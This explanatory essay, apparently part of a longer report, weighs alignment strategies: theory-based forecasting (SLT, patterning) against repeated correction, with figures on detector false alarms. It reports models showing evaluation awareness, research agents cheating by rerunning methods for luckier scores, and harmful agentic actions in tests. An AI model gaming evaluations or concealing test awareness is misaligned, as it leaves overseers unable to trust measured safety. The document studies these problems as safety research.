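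Leike reports early signs of evaluation awareness in Anthropic's models. While developing Claude Opus 4.5, his colleagues found a dataset that caused much of this awareness and removed it from training. The finished model was much less aware of tests and much less misaligned. If awareness had been the main reason for good scores, reducing it should have made the scores worse. Other parts of the training may also have changed, so this was not a controlled experiment. Leike's best guess is that awareness has some effect, but a small one compared with the overall progress. He does not extend this to other companies' models.

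In their experiments on larger models, Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected any training method that increased evaluation awareness. This safeguard is sensible, but it works only if researchers can detect the awareness, because a model that recognised a test without showing it would pass.

### What a fair test would require

Researchers could test all these assumptions together by checking the tool's forecasts. Suppose they plan 200 training runs for reward models, each on a different preference dataset. Before each run, they use the theory to calculate the probability that the model's accuracy on RM-Bench will be more than 30 points higher on Easy comparisons than on Hard ones. They store these forecasts where nobody can alter them, and another group trains the models.

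The datasets, and preferably some of the model families, must be new to the method, because researchers who have seen the results can adjust a target or a sampler until the method seems to work. Patterning has not yet met this condition.

Methods that need less compute should also forecast the same runs. One could always predict the average rate from earlier runs, another could train a very small model on the same data, and a third could use a language model to read the data. If the small model forecasts the bias as well as the theory does, a developer has no reason to run the sampler. The researchers should also publish every forecast, including false alarms and cases where the sampler failed, because readers can't calculate an error rate from the successes alone.

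Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study already has some of these features. Each agent had to describe its method in writing before training, and the system then locked the description. The operating system kept one benchmark out of the agents' reach. The locked descriptions prevent the agents from reinterpreting a method afterwards, but they aren't forecasts because they contained no predicted results.

The study also shows why selection matters. Its monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Honest researchers who try many methods and report the best one face a similar bias. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score would be about 13 points too high on average. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge this bias and tested the methods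 they selected in a separate audit.

### What an alarm is worth when faults are rare

Suppose 1 per cent of training runs go wrong, and a detector catches 90 per cent of the bad runs but also flags 10 per cent of the good ones. The probability that a flagged run is bad is

| Share of runs that go wrong | 10% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
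| 1% | 8% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

An alarm that is right 8 per cent of the time can still be useful for deciding which runs get a week of extra tests, because those runs are eight times as likely as usual to be faulty. But if the developer abandoned every expensive run that set off the alarm, eleven out of twelve abandoned runs would have been good. When there is no alarm, the probability of a fault falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

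If a second detector with the same error rates also gave an alarm, the 8 per cent would rise to 45 per cent, but only if the two detectors' errors were independent. Detectors based on two measures of the same loss landscape may not have independent errors. In Ji and colleagues' final checkpoint, for example, the estimate of λ and the Fisher trace ranked the network's components almost identically.

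Error rates are also hard to measure precisely. If a detector flags 10 of 100 good runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 5.5 to 17.4 per cent, so the share of alarms that are correct could be from 14 per cent down to 5 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 per cent, researchers would need about 300 good runs with no alarms. No company trains 300 frontier models, so the error rates will have to come from small models, and a developer who relies on them is assuming that they carry over to frontier models.

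### Confidence before training, or repeated correction

Resolution argues for seeking confidence before training because companies observe alignment in situations they control, such as training and chosen tests, but need a principled reason to expect it in situations they can't control. That reason could come from a better science of learning, or from a proof that, under stated assumptions, a training procedure approaches a tolerably low rate of unsafe behaviour as time and data increase. Resolution does not aim to prove this for neural networks themselves, and it says that experiments could always add to the confidence a proof provides.

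Irving's argument is about distribution shift. Almost all of today's evidence comes from models that are below human level in many respects, not from the systems he is worried about. He recalls disagreeing about this with Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, in 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. Amodei expected that a model trained on enough good behaviour would still behave well when scaled up. Irving thinks researchers can study that later situation in advance, through small experiments that reproduce a specific obstacle or through mathematical models of it.

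Leike thinks developers can manage with testing and correction for longer than this suggests, because they only need to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and can be trusted to do it, rather than align a superintelligence directly. Since the model's abilities would be close to human, experts could still check its work. He is optimistic because simple measures have worked well. For example, after Anthropic added some targeted training data, the rate of harmful actions by its models acting as agents in its tests fell to essentially zero, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

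According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes, since progress is smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's August 2026 result is the strongest evidence for repeated correction. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, reduced all ten faults without a significant loss on three tests of general ability. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. The leading methods also improved results on the hidden benchmarks, and the methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, 28 safety researchers also proposed methods,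 and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal every time. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

In a further experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65 per cent of the safety gap with around 2,400 examples, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising its score on the same automated audit that produced these figures. The two models were also close in ability, at 156 and 158 on a general capability index, so we can learn little from the experiment about whether a model can correct a much stronger successor. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, addresses part of that problem. Their agents outperformed human researchers at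 finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

These results make a good case for correction when a fault can be measured reliably. They don't settle the disagreement with Resolution, which concerns faults that nobody has measured or that appear only in more capable systems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner recognise this gap and suggest training a model to predict each new generation's failures from what developers knew about the previous one. This would produce the kind of forecast theorists want to make, but it wouldn't depend on a theory. It would be a natural baseline for SLT.

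The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Leike writes that current alignment work is "on easy mode" and that supervising models whose actions people can't understand is an unsolved problem. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told the publication Transformer much the same. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that watching for failures and fixing them is roughly fine today, but that AI systems that build their successors will require better techniques.

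They differ mainly over whether people would notice mistakes in automated alignment research. A commenter on Leike's essay points out that human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes. Many copies of one model could share a subtle error that affects every stage of the work. The objection also applies to Resolution, which plans to automate much of its research. Resolution expects checking ideas against both proofs and experiments to filter out more errors than experiments alone would, but it is not confident that automation will succeed in time.

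### Critics of developmental interpretability

Some critics think SLT is promising but doubt developmental interpretability, the programme Timaeus built around it. They object that the programme centres on phase transitions. A developer needs to know when a network will generalise correctly, whether or not it learned in distinct stages. The critics also share two familiar complaints about SLT, that it describes Bayesian inference instead of a practical training algorithm and that it doesn't explain what makes neural networks different from other singular models.

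Murfet conceded part of this in 2024, when he told AXRP that no rigorous argument connects transitions in the posterior with stages in training, and that interpreting the small bumps in a loss curve without other evidence "would feel like tea leaf reading". He defended the approach by saying that his group's other measurements had found stages with different content, most of which did not show in the loss. The later work on patterning addresses the objection better, because it changes how models generalise and does not depend on finding a phase transition.

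### Better control could also speed up capabilities

A developer who can control what a network learns can use that control to make it more capable. Some of the most useful results from theories of learning have already helped with capabilities. μP reduces the compute needed to tune large models, and reweighting text by when a model learns each token made the loss fall faster. Patterning can be aimed at any measurable target, so a company could choose a programming benchmark instead of a bias. Leike similarly says that the simpler interventions that make Claude behave better could also be used to make it malicious.

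In 2024, Murfet said that whether better theory would speed up dangerous AI depends on what limits AI progress. If progress will stall until someone understands learning more deeply, then a better theory could remove the obstacle and bring dangerous systems sooner. If existing methods are enough, those systems will arrive anyway and theory adds little risk. He leaned towards the second view, because capabilities had needed almost no theory so far, while alignment seemed to need it. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, added that the same question applies to alignment. The case for theory is strongest if alignment needs it and capabilities don't.

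Murfet also admitted that he had no systematic way to weigh the benefits against the risks. A single theoretical result can lead to many others, so its effects are hard to foresee. His group tried to choose topics that seemed to help alignment more than capabilities. He said he would consider theory relatively less valuable if companies solved the core problems of alignment by experiment while capabilities stalled. Since then, companies have made progress on the faults they can measure, but capabilities have kept advancing.

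Resolution publishes its work openly by default, after a review for possible harmful uses. The review can hold back a particular result, but it can't control which targets other developers choose for patterning, because the method is already public.
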